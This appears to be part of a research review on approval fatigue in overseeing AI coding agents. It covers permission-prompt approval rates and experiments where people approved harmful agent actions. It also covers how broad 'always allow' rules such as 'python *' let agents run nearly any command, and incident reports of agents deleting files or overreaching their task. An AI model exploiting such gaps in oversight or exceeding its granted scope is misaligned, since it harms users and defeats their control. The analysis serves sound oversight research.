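The low-prevalence effect, like the earlier calculation of when reading is worthwhile, depends on the share of harmful requests, not their number. It therefore supports the volume thesis only where the extra requests are mostly harmless. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after each display whether they had been right. Users of an agent get similar feedback, because almost every approval appears to turn out fine.

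### Misses among a dozen requests

People also approve harmful requests when there are few requests and many of them are harmful, so tiredness and rarity don't seem to be the whole explanation. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, six of them harmful. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 66 of 120 harmful requests, or 55%. The median decision took 16 seconds, so most decisions weren't reflexive.

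The prompt left out information that the people approving commands needed. In the researchers' main example, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send a report to that auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nobody could tell from this request alone that the agent has filled the file with the raw invoice rows the user wanted to keep back.

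Approvals of harmful requests fell to 43% among participants whose prompt included the exact details of the action. The rate was 33% when the prompt also included the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps, and 24% with a version that spelled out the combined consequence. It is uncertain whether the consequence statement improved on the log, because the adjusted difference between them was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 8% with the conventional prompt to 14% with the consequence statement. The sample was small, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

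Better information might have prevented more than half of the misses with the conventional prompt, but participants still approved nearly a quarter of harmful requests when the consequence was on the screen. Missing information was therefore not the only cause, and fatigue seems an unlikely one after only a dozen requests.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people from outside the software industry as they supervised an agent through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. The misses are hard to interpret because overreach isn't always unwelcome. Thirty participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would appreciate,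 but only seven let it post publicly that the user was away. Participants seem to have used judgment, even though they spent only about eight seconds on each action.

Another 35 participants first set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule could always allow the action, never allow it, or have the agent ask, and participants chose "ask" for 81% of them. They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually. If fewer prompts made people more careful, the rule-setters should have approved a smaller share. Yan cannot explain the result, and the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the rule-setters saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about. They may also have felt that setting the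 rules had already dealt with the risk.

People can miss problems even without a stream of approval prompts. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants completed everyday and professional tasks with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised, and only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. That is even lower than the rate in Anthropic's study, but the researchers designed these deceptions to be hard to spot, while the commands in Anthropic's study were supposed to be easy to spot.

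In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants completed eight tasks on websites with manipulative designs by themselves and watched an agent do eight more. They signalled disagreement by skipping and approval by letting the playback run, so a participant who had stopped watching would have been counted as approving everything. Hossain and colleagues report that overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation, but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

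People are also poor judges of how well they are supervising. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a fault that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they often missed the faults that passed the checks while feeling highly confident. Some saw evidence of such a fault and misread it. In Yan's study, too, participants reported a strong sense of control whichever system they used, including the one that let the most overreach through.

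## Records of what users do with agreements, warnings and agent prompts

Logs of ordinary use avoid two problems with experiments, where people usually know that someone is watching and have little to lose. Some logs also cover millions of decisions. But nobody plants dangerous requests in ordinary use, so a log often doesn't show clearly which requests people should have refused.

### Shoppers who open the licence

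Defenders of unread contracts often hope that a few careful readers will keep the terms fair for everyone. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde set out this "informed minority" argument in 1979. It applies when sellers can't tell who has read the contract, so they must offer everyone the same terms. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an American appeals court enforced a software licence partly because it expected competition among vendors to protect consumers.

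Hillman and Rachlinski worried that too few people would read the terms for this to work. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in every thousand retail shoppers opened the licence agreement.

An earlier version of the paper, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), gives more detail on a smaller sample. Households had agreed to let a research company log every page they visited. In January 2007, they made 120,545 visits of at least two pages to software retailers, and opened a licence in 55 of them. The median time on the licence page in those 55 visits was 29 seconds, while a typical licence would take at least eight minutes to read. Many of the visitors to the retailers may not have been shopping, so the researchers also looked separately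 at the 3,534 people who had started to check out. Six of them (0.17%) had opened a licence.

To judge whether this was enough, Bakos and colleagues used the price of maintenance and support to estimate that good terms cost a seller about 20% of the product's price. Suppose 1,000 people want a $100 program that costs almost nothing to copy. Good terms would cost the seller $20 per sale, or $20,000 in total. If bad terms drove away everyone who read them, the seller would need 200 readers among its customers for good terms to pay for themselves. With only two readers, bad terms would lose the seller $200 in sales and save it nearly $20,000.

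More generally, the share of readers must be at least *c*/*p*, where *c* is the extra cost of good terms per sale and *p* is the price. On these figures the minimum is 20%, at least a hundred times the share who opened a licence.

So careful readers are very unlikely to keep software licences fair. Something else might, such as sellers' concern for their reputation, which the study couldn't test. In earlier research on 647 licences, Marotta-Wurgler found that almost all were harsher than the law's default rules, but not all were as harsh as the law allowed. Shoppers didn't seem to learn about the terms elsewhere, either. Bakos and colleagues checked visits to 25 popular review and technology sites and found only three shoppers who had looked at anything about licence terms.

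Their sample left out companies that made customers click "I agree" while checking out. Marotta-Wurgler's *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* therefore compared retailers that required the click with those that didn't, using data on 47,399 households and 81 retailers. Requiring the click raised readership by only about 0.36 percentage points, even though she counted anyone who spent a second on the licence page as a reader. She concluded that people skipped the contract because they expected to gain little from reading it, not because finding it took effort.

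This fits the earlier calculation of when reading is worthwhile. So does the finding that visitors opened licences for free software about three times as often as those for retail software, perhaps because free software seemed more suspicious. But they still opened the licences for free software in only 0.14% of visits.

We can learn little about fatigue from these records. They show that people don't read licences, but not whether people ever did, or whether someone who saw only one licence a year would be more likely to open it.

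### Browser warnings that people obeyed

People do take notice of some requests. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded what people did with 25,405,944 security warnings in Firefox and Chrome, mostly in May and June 2013. Malware warnings concern sites that may install harmful software, and phishing warnings concern sites that try to trick people, for instance into giving up their passwords. SSL warnings appear when the browser can't confirm a site's identity. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through to reach the site.

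| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The browsers' list of malware and phishing sites was almost never wrong, so nearly everyone who clicked through those warnings was taking a real risk. We can therefore calculate a catch rate, the share of real dangers that people refused, which is not possible with most logs. People turned back from these dangerous sites 77% to 93% of the time, whereas Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands.

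The SSL figures are harder to interpret because a badly configured website can trigger the same warning as an attack. Earlier research found that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites set off false warnings. Many of the people who clicked through may have been right to do so.

Part of the gap between the browsers' click-through rates was due to which warnings were counted. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite the warning. This person's click-through rate would be 90% in Chrome but 50% in Firefox. Agent logs have a similar problem, because many later approvals go unrecorded once a user picks "always allow". Chrome also blocked some important sites outright, where people might have been more careful if given the choice. Akhawe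 and Felt calculate that this blocking could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

They also found signs of fatigue. Chrome's most common SSL error, a certificate from an unrecognised issuer, accounted for 56% of its SSL warnings, and people clicked through 81.8% of these. Expired certificates accounted for 17.6% of the warnings, and people clicked through 57.4%. People also clicked through the common error faster, with about half of the clicks coming within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

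However, Akhawe and Felt use the same 24-point difference as evidence that some people were paying attention. Chrome named the error in the main text of the warning, so people may have read it and judged the errors differently. An expired certificate is surprising on a site that worked last week, but a site with an unrecognised issuer shows the same warning every time, and a regular visitor may have decided long ago that it is safe. Some Firefox users were clearly thinking as they bypassed the warning, because about a fifth of the time, people who opened the dialog for accepting a site unticked the box that would have made their choice permanent.

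All of these warnings were rare compared with the sixty prompts our developer gets in a day. Copies of Chrome that showed any SSL warnings averaged 3.7 in about a month, and the equivalent averages were 2.8 for malware warnings and 1.9 for phishing warnings. So the people who obeyed browser warnings had not just dismissed dozens of others, which fits the volume thesis. But these were also full-page warnings against continuing, and the malware and phishing ones were nearly always right. Their rarity or any of these other features could explain why people obeyed them.

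The browser data are also a reason to be cautious about laboratory results. In two earlier laboratory studies of a similar Firefox warning, 55% to 80% of participants clicked through, compared with 33% in ordinary use. In one of those studies, 46% of participants said they clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. The warning's wording changed after those studies, which may explain part of the difference. Still, Anthropic's testers may have been more careless in a test environment than they would be at work.

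Developers answer most agents' prompts, so it would be useful to know whether technical skill makes people more careful. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 18.2% of Firefox's malware warnings, compared with 7.1% for Windows users. But Windows users clicked through Chrome's malware warning more often than Linux users did.

### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

In early 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, it was reporting 97%. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing "Approve for me" in Kiro*, report that users of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, approved 97.1% of permission requests in a one-week sample of command-line sessions. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of tool calls (single actions such as running a command or editing a file).

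Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* treats the 93% figure as a sign that human approval has become "a formality". Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks the rate is high enough to suggest that many users click through by reflex.

They may well do so, but the approval rate is poor evidence of it, as in the earlier comparison between a perfect reviewer and one who approves everything. If 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer refuses 10, while users who approve 97% refuse 30. Whether those users review well depends on whether the 30 include the 10 harmful requests.

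| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused (of 10) | Harmless requests refused (of 990) | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 99% | 100% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Careful but fussy | 10 | 20 | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses only harmless requests | 0 | 30 | 97% | 0% |

The catch rate can't be higher than the share of requests users refuse divided by the share that are harmful. If 10% of requests were harmful, a 97% approval rate would mean users caught at most 30% of them. But if no more than 3% are harmful, the catch rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Neither company says how many of its agent's requests are harmful.

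Kiro's automated reviewer is a useful comparison because software doesn't get tired. According to Giri and Raina, it approved roughly 97% of the actions it reviewed during a week of use inside Amazon, referred about 2% to the user and blocked fewer than 1%. People had reviewed different actions, so the match with the human figure is partly a coincidence, but the result shows that a reviewer can approve 97% of requests without being fatigued. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, yet it stopped 83% of a separate set of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped.

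The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Growing fatigue could explain why refusals fell by more than half in a few months, but the agent may have started making fewer requests that deserved refusal. The people still answering prompts in August may also have been a different group, because the automated reviewer had become available by then. Anthropic doesn't say which users or dates either figure covers.

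### Why people reject plans

Claude Code can also write a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

This suggests that the users still read some requests. A plan usually covers a whole task, so users see far fewer plans than permission prompts, and rejecting a bad one can save them hours of repair work. If people still examine rare requests that matter to them, too many trivial requests could be making them careless about the rest.

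But a developer can reject a plan without being alarmed by it, perhaps because they prefer another database or remember a requirement they forgot to mention. A plan for a large task is also much more likely to need changes than a command to run the tests, so people could read both with equal care and still reject far more plans. The 39% figure has the same weakness as the 97% figure, because we don't know how many of the plans deserved to be rejected. Plans also differ from commands in content and importance, so researchers would have to compare people who see many plans with people who see few to isolate the effect of frequency.

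Users also object often in independent logs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their work with coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back on its response in another 45.7%, often to correct it or report that something had failed. They did this about as often when the agent had written more than 99% of the code.

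By a rough calculation, users object to an agent's work far more often than they would refuse its permission prompts. The sessions in this collection averaged about 13 user messages and 110 tool calls. If all the agents had asked for permission as often as Kiro, a session would have contained about 17 prompts. At Kiro's approval rate, the user would have refused one prompt every two sessions, while objecting to the agent's work about six times per session.

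These developers seem to pay attention to whether the agent is doing the job properly, which is somewhat reassuring. But they made most of their objections after the agent had finished its turn, which is too late if it has deleted a folder. People who volunteer to publish their sessions may also be more engaged than most.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which reviews earlier usage data, reports that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than new users but also interrupted the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase in interruptions as small. Some of these users may have stopped checking each step because they would rather watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. An interruption is better evidence of attention than an approval, because a user has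 to notice something before interrupting but can approve a prompt without reading it.

### What logs would need to show

A log could provide better evidence of inattention if it recorded how many harmful requests users refused, how long they took to decide, and which approvals they later regretted.

Anthropic came close to measuring a catch rate with real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. It also rated how clearly the user had asked for the action. The agent took an action rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

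These figures show that serious harm sometimes occurs despite manual approval, but they don't show how often. They cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many there were. Users also chose their own mode, and those doing risky work may have preferred to approve actions themselves, as the company recommends for production systems. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the user saw a prompt for the harmful action or had already allowed it through a standing permission.

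Anthropic may already have better data. Its 52 overstepping actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, but the company doesn't say how many fell into each group. If it gave those counts and said which flagged actions an employee had approved at a prompt, outsiders could estimate how often employees catch harmful actions in real work. The estimate would be too high, because it would leave out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

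Baumann and colleagues show how a separate measure of harm can make an acceptance rate more informative. Developers kept 65% of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything, but 56% when they shared the writing with it. They point out that the higher rate could mean either better code or less scrutiny. Their security scan of the code found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly everything, and 0.15 when developers shared the work. The projects may have differed in other ways, but the scan results seem to make better code a less likely explanation.

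Response times are much easier to collect, but neither Anthropic nor Amazon published any with its approval rates. In the browser study, 47% of the people who clicked through an SSL warning did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who turned back did so within 3.5 seconds. Akhawe and Felt infer that people who click through often give the warning less thought.

Speed alone doesn't show whether an answer is good, because people can judge a familiar command quickly and can also answer slowly but badly, as in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. It would be more informative to see whether the same person slows down for an unusual command. Someone who takes half a second to approve both `npm test` and a command that deletes a database is probably not reading either.

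The best available evidence on regret comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned the prompts off, and in 31, the prompt hadn't made clear what the command would do to the user's files (a few reports involved both problems). These numbers probably understate careless approval, because people may be reluctant to report that they clicked "Yes" without reading.

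## What an "always allow" permission covers

A developer who is tired of approval prompts can usually reduce them by choosing "always allow" in the prompt itself. This option bears on the fifth premise of the volume argument, that no earlier judgment covers the requests people have stopped judging. If choosing "always allow" reflects a real judgment, a day without any prompts can be fully consensual. But if people choose it only to get rid of the prompt, one hollow approval may cover thousands of later actions.

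### From one command to almost any command

Standing permissions vary widely in scope. The narrowest covers one exact command. In Claude Code, users can widen a rule with an asterisk, which stands for any text. According to Anthropic's documentation, `git log *` allows only commands that begin with `git log`, while `git *` allows any command in Git, a program for tracking versions of code. The broadest permission is a mode that skips the prompts altogether, which Anthropic tells users to keep for isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage.

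Permissions also differ in how long they last and whom they apply to. Claude Code keeps a saved rule for a shell command across sessions, but permission to edit files expires when the session ends. A team can also store its rules with the code and share them with every developer in the organisation, so some people work under standing permissions that a colleague chose.

A short rule can look much narrower than it is.

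| Rule | What the agent can run without asking |
|---|---|
| `npm test` | That exact command |
| `git log *` | Any `git log` command |
| `git * main` | Any Git command ending in "main", including some that make Git start another program |
| `devbox run *` | Whatever follows those words, including a command that deletes the current folder |
| `python *` | Any program written in Python |

The rule for Python permits almost anything, because the agent can write a whole program into a single command. If a developer forbids `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, but allows `python *`, the agent can still delete files with a line of Python. It can also read passwords or upload a customer list. Anthropic describes rules like this as "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing every shell command.

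People may end up with broad rules because narrow ones often fail to stop the prompts. *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes a week of experiments with more than 80 permission patterns for Claude Code. Prompts kept appearing, and the developer eventually replaced the patterns with one broad allowance. Some of the trouble came from chains of commands, such as one that changed folder, fetched other people's changes and listed the latest few. According to its current documentation, Claude Code checks each command in a chain separately.

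Agents also rarely write the same long command twice. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a user asks OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to replace one word in one file. Codex wraps the edit in a script with checks and error messages, then offers not to ask again about `sed -i`, which can edit any file the user can change. An approval that covered only that exact script would be safer but nearly useless, since Codex is unlikely to write it again. The researchers suggest attaching rules to files instead of commands. A user could then let the agent read a folder but never write to it, whatever command the agent tried.

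### How many people use broad permissions

According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing shell commands by June 2026. The company says that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules that looked more limited, covering Python or similar programs, but amounted to the same thing. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had let the agent run almost any command. If they cover only those who had written a rule, about 24% of active users had done so.

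Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had turned off prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure combines people who exempted only `npm test` with people who exempted everything, so we can infer little from it about how much they allowed. The share of interactive sessions that began with prompts off, 25%, is more informative. For Kiro, Giri and Raina report an equivalent figure of 13.4% of command-line sessions in a one-week sample.

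These figures are shares of sessions, so a few heavy users could account for many of them. Neither company says how many sessions ran in a container or another sealed environment. That number would be the most useful for judging consent, because turning off prompts is sensible in a disposable container but reckless on a laptop that holds the company's passwords.

Anthropic no longer applies the broadest "always allow" rules in every mode. When its automated reviewer is on, Claude Code suspends any rule that would permit arbitrary code, because commands covered by that rule would otherwise skip the reviewer. The rule stays in the user's settings and applies again when the user leaves that mode. Anthropic is therefore temporarily overriding permissions that users formally gave.

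### Damage after blanket approval

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* uses 290 reports on 13 agents, collected from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from GitHub issues. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had hurt anyone. Among the incidents and attacks where the researchers could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent loss.

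Records of user behaviour showed that people had turned off the prompts in 80 of the 290 cases. The researchers conclude that "excessive, uninformative approval prompts drive users to always allow". This is plausible, and some users complain of answering hundreds of prompts in a session. But a report of damage often shows that the prompts were off without showing why. The researchers also use earlier work on decision fatigue to explain the pattern, so the reports are not independent proof that fatigue caused it.

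We also can't easily tell how much blanket approval adds to the danger. The 80 cases make up 28% of the reports, while 25% of Claude Code sessions began with prompts off in June 2026. These figures cover different products and periods, so the comparison is very rough. Still, if about a quarter of all sessions run without prompts, we would expect them to produce a similar share of the damage reports even if turning off prompts made no difference. To measure the added risk, researchers would need the rate of damage per session with and without prompts, for similar work.

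One user of Cursor, an AI code editor, reported turning off its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had a good reason to allow deletions, but the permission covered far more than the duplicate files.

An agent can also stay within its permissions and do things nobody asked for without causing a catastrophe. A developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed other projects too. Another developer found that an agent with full permission had created extra files and rewritten the project's introductory document.

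### When the standing rule is "ask me"

In August 2026, Yan tested plain-language rules about consequences, such as spending money, as a possible improvement on rules about commands. The 35 participants who set four rules before supervising an agent's scripted day blocked about 20 percentage points fewer overreaching actions than people who approved every action individually, with a plausible range of 8 to 32 points.

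It would be natural to blame careless "always allow" rules, but they caused little of the damage.

| Participant's rule | Overreaching actions | Blocked | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Never allow | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| Ask me | 199 | 66 | 133 |
| Total | 245 | 97 | 148 |

Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. When they had set rules in advance, those rules blocked 31 of 46 overreaching actions (67%). When they had chosen to decide later, they refused only 33%. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of advance rules, since people who chose "never" were probably more cautious to begin with.

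Participants had reasons for putting off the decision. Before writing their rules, they said how they would want the agent to handle two examples in each category. Their two answers differed in 66 of 140 cases, and 53 of those cases became "ask" rules. Someone who would let an agent pay for a requested taxi but not for a lounge pass can't express that with one rule about spending money.

But mixed feelings don't explain everything. All the private-data actions in the scripted day went beyond what the user had requested, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking any requested work. Participants couldn't have known this, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". When prompted about overreaching actions they had earlier said the agent should never take, participants approved 24 of 56.

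It isn't obvious which answer better reflects what these participants wanted. They knew more about the situation when they answered the prompt, which favors the later answer. But they gave the earlier one before the agent had started making requests, when they had no task to hurry back to. If someone has ruled something out in calm conditions, a quick click in the middle of a task seems like weak evidence that they have changed their mind.

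The experiment was limited because nothing real was at stake, the categories were coarse, and the day had only 18 actions. Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after filling the other groups, although the result was similar among the participants recruited before that. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but saved little time. Participants who wrote rules averaged 129 seconds, including the time they spent on the rules, compared with 142 seconds for those who approved every action.

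### Delegation or escape

Someone may grant a standing permission as a considered delegation, as when they authorise an accountant to file their taxes, or just to stop being asked. The click looks the same in both cases, so we need other ways to tell them apart. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which examines agents that act inside people's online accounts, proposes that a valid authorisation must be explicit, granular, specific to a task and revocable. Those conditions suggest asking what the person could foresee, what limits the permission had, and how easily they could withdraw it. For the volume argument, it also matters when they granted the permission.

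By Dougherty's reasoning about surprises, a person can consent to a range of actions they only roughly have in mind, so foreseeability doesn't require a list of every future command. *Delegation Rights* counts an authorisation as explicit only if the user knows which data the agent can see, how long its access lasts, what it may do and which actions still need confirmation. A developer who allows `git log *` could probably specify all of this, but one who allows `python *` could say only what they expect the agent to do, not what they have permitted.

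Limits on what a permission covers have to hold even when the agent does something unexpected. A sandbox, which confines a program to certain files or connections, can provide such limits, and so can exceptions to the permission. Some of the developers interviewed by Salerno and colleagues approved nearly everything in advance but kept particular commands, credentials or sensitive code off-limits, which suggests they had thought about what could go wrong. In the same researchers' survey, 22.4% of respondents refused blanket permission and preferred to answer each time.

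Users often can't set good limits at the start because nobody yet knows what the task will require. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests authorising in stages. The user first allows limited exploration, and the agent uses what it learns to look for a plan that fits within that permission. If it can't find one, it asks separately for wider access. This adds a prompt, but by then the user has a plan to judge.

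Standing permissions need to be easy to withdraw because they stay in effect after the person has stopped thinking about them. *Delegation Rights* warns that without effective revocation, delegation starts to resemble handing over the account. Michael and Roesner found that only six of 21 proposed permission systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission, and two of those six allowed it only between sessions. Commercial agents mostly did better, but Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke access to a folder within the app for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it when reopened.

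Even when revocation works well, it applies only to future actions. It can't undo the disclosure of a password the agent has already shared with a stranger. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that if an agent has already sent a request, withdrawing permission may stop it from trying again but leave the user unsure whether the original request went through.

Timing is the hardest of these tests to apply. Giri and Raina say that many Kiro users turned off approvals after enough prompts, which sounds like an escape from the prompts, but they give no figures on when this happened. The Decoder reports that new Claude Code users fully auto-approved about 20% of their sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Claude Code's own prompts can hardly have worn out new users, so at least some people turn on automatic approval before fatigue sets in. The later rise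 could reflect fatigue, growing trust or both, though the interruption rate also rose, from 5% to 9%.

A tired user can still make a good decision. Anthropic describes two ways for tired users to escape the prompts, a sandbox and a setting whose name begins with "dangerously", but setting up a sandbox requires thought about what the agent should be able to reach. The developer in *Stop asking me* was plainly tired of prompts and had also spent a week thinking about permissions. Choosing a permission late in the day is evidence that the person wanted to escape the prompts, but that doesn't make the consent hollow. It is hollow if the person never considered what the permission would allow.

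This is also a reason not to infer standing permissions from users' past approvals, as some proposed systems do. Salerno and colleagues argue that designers shouldn't treat repeated approval as evidence that a user wants the same decision made for them in future, because it may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Otherwise, sixty hollow approvals could become a permanent rule that the user never chose.

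### Testing one rule

Suppose the developer reaches the sixtieth prompt and picks "Yes, and don't ask again for: `npm test *`". The rule looks harmless because the developer has run the tests many times and knows roughly what they do.

The developer who approved `npm test` could foresee ordinary test runs. But the command runs whatever the project's settings define as its tests, and tests are themselves programs. Next month, a colleague might add one that empties a database and fills it with sample data. The developer probably couldn't have foreseen that, but the rule would still allow it, because Claude Code saved the rule for later sessions and the command hasn't changed.

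The limits of an "always allow" permission depend on what else the developer has allowed. If Claude Code still asks before editing files, the developer can notice a dangerous new test. If the developer has also allowed edits for the rest of the session, Claude Code can write a program into a test file and run it with `npm test`. Together, the two permissions allow almost as much as `python *`, which is another case of aggregation. A sandbox without access to the real database would prevent the worst outcome.

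A user who remembers an "always allow" rule can easily withdraw it. According to Anthropic, the command `/permissions` lists every rule and the file it comes from, and a rule the user removes stops working from the agent's next action. But an "always allow" rule has no expiry date, and a developer who never sees another prompt for `npm test` has little to remind them that the rule exists.

The developer chose the rule after fifty-nine interruptions. For `npm test` in a familiar project, they very likely would have made the same choice at the first prompt, so fatigue probably didn't change the decision. It is much less certain that they would have approved a rule like `python *` that early.

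The permission therefore seems valid for ordinary test runs, even though the developer was tired when they gave it. It doesn't cover a program that the agent has hidden in a test file, or a new test that wipes a real database, because the developer didn't expect the command to do those things. Claude Code will still run both without asking, because the rule matches the text of the command.

### Broad consent in biobanks

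Medical researchers faced a similar problem when they began storing tissue and data for studies not yet planned. The older norm was to ask participants again before each study. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* explains that this became difficult because biobanks have so many participants and start new studies so often. Many biobanks now ask for broad consent instead, where a person agrees once to a general range of future research.

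Critics object that people can't give informed consent to research that no one can describe to them. *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research*, a review of the evidence and ethics, notes that researchers often can't disclose the details, risks or benefits when they ask for consent. A donor might support cancer research but strongly object to another study, and broad consent gives them no chance to say so when that study comes along.

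Defenders reply that donors agree to a system of governance, not to each study. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* sets out this view. On this view, a donor gives control to a group they trust, and the consent can respect their autonomy if they deliberated about joining. A committee, which should include participants, then oversees the research. The defence relies on more than the original agreement, because someone has to keep checking that new studies stay within it.

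*Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* distinguishes broad consent from blanket consent, which permits any future use without restriction. Turning off every prompt on an ordinary laptop is closer to blanket consent, because the developer has accepted an unlimited range of actions and no committee will review them. A permission confined to a sandbox, with some actions still off-limits and a record that somebody reads, is more like broad consent.

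A developer often knows the project well and can describe the work they expect, whereas a donor can't know what scientists will want to study in ten years. But a donor usually decides at enrolment, before requests from individual studies would have begun. A developer is often offered "always allow" in the middle of a task, in the same dialog box that is holding up the work.

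## What users say about why they approve

Several groups of researchers have asked internet users and, more recently, software developers whether they thought before they clicked. The answers are the most direct evidence of people's reasons, but people don't always know or admit why they clicked.

### Too many requests, or all the same

Ploug and Holm used an online questionnaire in Denmark to look for routinisation, their term for consent given out of habit, without reflection. They recruited mainly through Facebook and received 1,372 valid responses. The respondents were 29 years old on average, and two-thirds were women. The main questions covered six kinds of service: installing software, webmail, online banking, shopping, public authorities' websites and social networks. 60% of respondents did not read the conditions of use for at least two of the six, and 10% did not read them for any.

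People who didn't read the conditions could tick one or more of eleven reasons. Ploug and Holm regard two of these as signs of a general loss of interest: that "it is too often that one is required to read such conditions" and that the conditions are all the same. Among non-readers, 72% ticked at least one of these two reasons for installing software, and 40% did so for using health websites.

Only the complaint about frequency directly supports the view that the volume of requests is to blame. People who think the conditions are all the same are judging their content, and if they are right, they have little reason to read them again. So at most 72% blamed the number of requests, and the real share could be much lower.

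Other respondents cited trust in the provider or low risk, which Ploug and Holm treated as milder cases. For social networks, 24% gave only reasons of this kind. Ploug and Holm were unsure whether people who said there was too much to read really lacked the time or were making excuses for a habit.

Respondents were also less likely to read updated conditions than the original ones. The gap ranged from about 7 percentage points for health websites to 36.5 for online shopping. Habit could explain this, but services often change their conditions without asking users to click again, so some users may not have known about the updates.

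For *Routinisation of informed consent in online health care systems* (2015), Ploug and Holm surveyed users of Sundhed.dk, the official Danish portal where patients can see their health records. The portal requires explicit consent to its terms and data-protection policy, but 79% of respondents had read half or less of the material. Their main reasons were its length, the low risk of using the portal, and how often they had to read "such things". The last reason suggests that much of the fatigue came from other websites. If so, a hospital or public agency that asks for consent only once may still get a careless answer, and it can't solve the problem by asking less often.

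### Reasons in people's own words

In *Blind Consent?*, Plaut and Bartlett (2011) asked 182 American undergraduates to explain in their own words how they dealt with click-through agreements. Open questions like this avoid suggesting reasons that people would not have thought of themselves. About 80% of the students said they read essentially nothing. Nearly a third of these non-readers said the agreements were too long, and about 30% said they were all the same. Just under a fifth said they had no choice, and similar shares said the agreements were irrelevant to them or that they didn't care. Being asked too often was not among the common answers.

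Plaut and Bartlett had expected students who saw more agreements to read fewer of them. They found no such link, whether they measured exposure by the students' own estimates or by their number of online purchases each month. This is only weak evidence against the volume thesis, because most of the students saw agreements often and only about 36 did any reading, which left little variation to study. Ploug and Holm (2014), in *Agreeing in Ignorance*, did find that daily internet use influenced routine agreement, as did gender, age and education, but hours online are a poor measure of how many requests a person gets.

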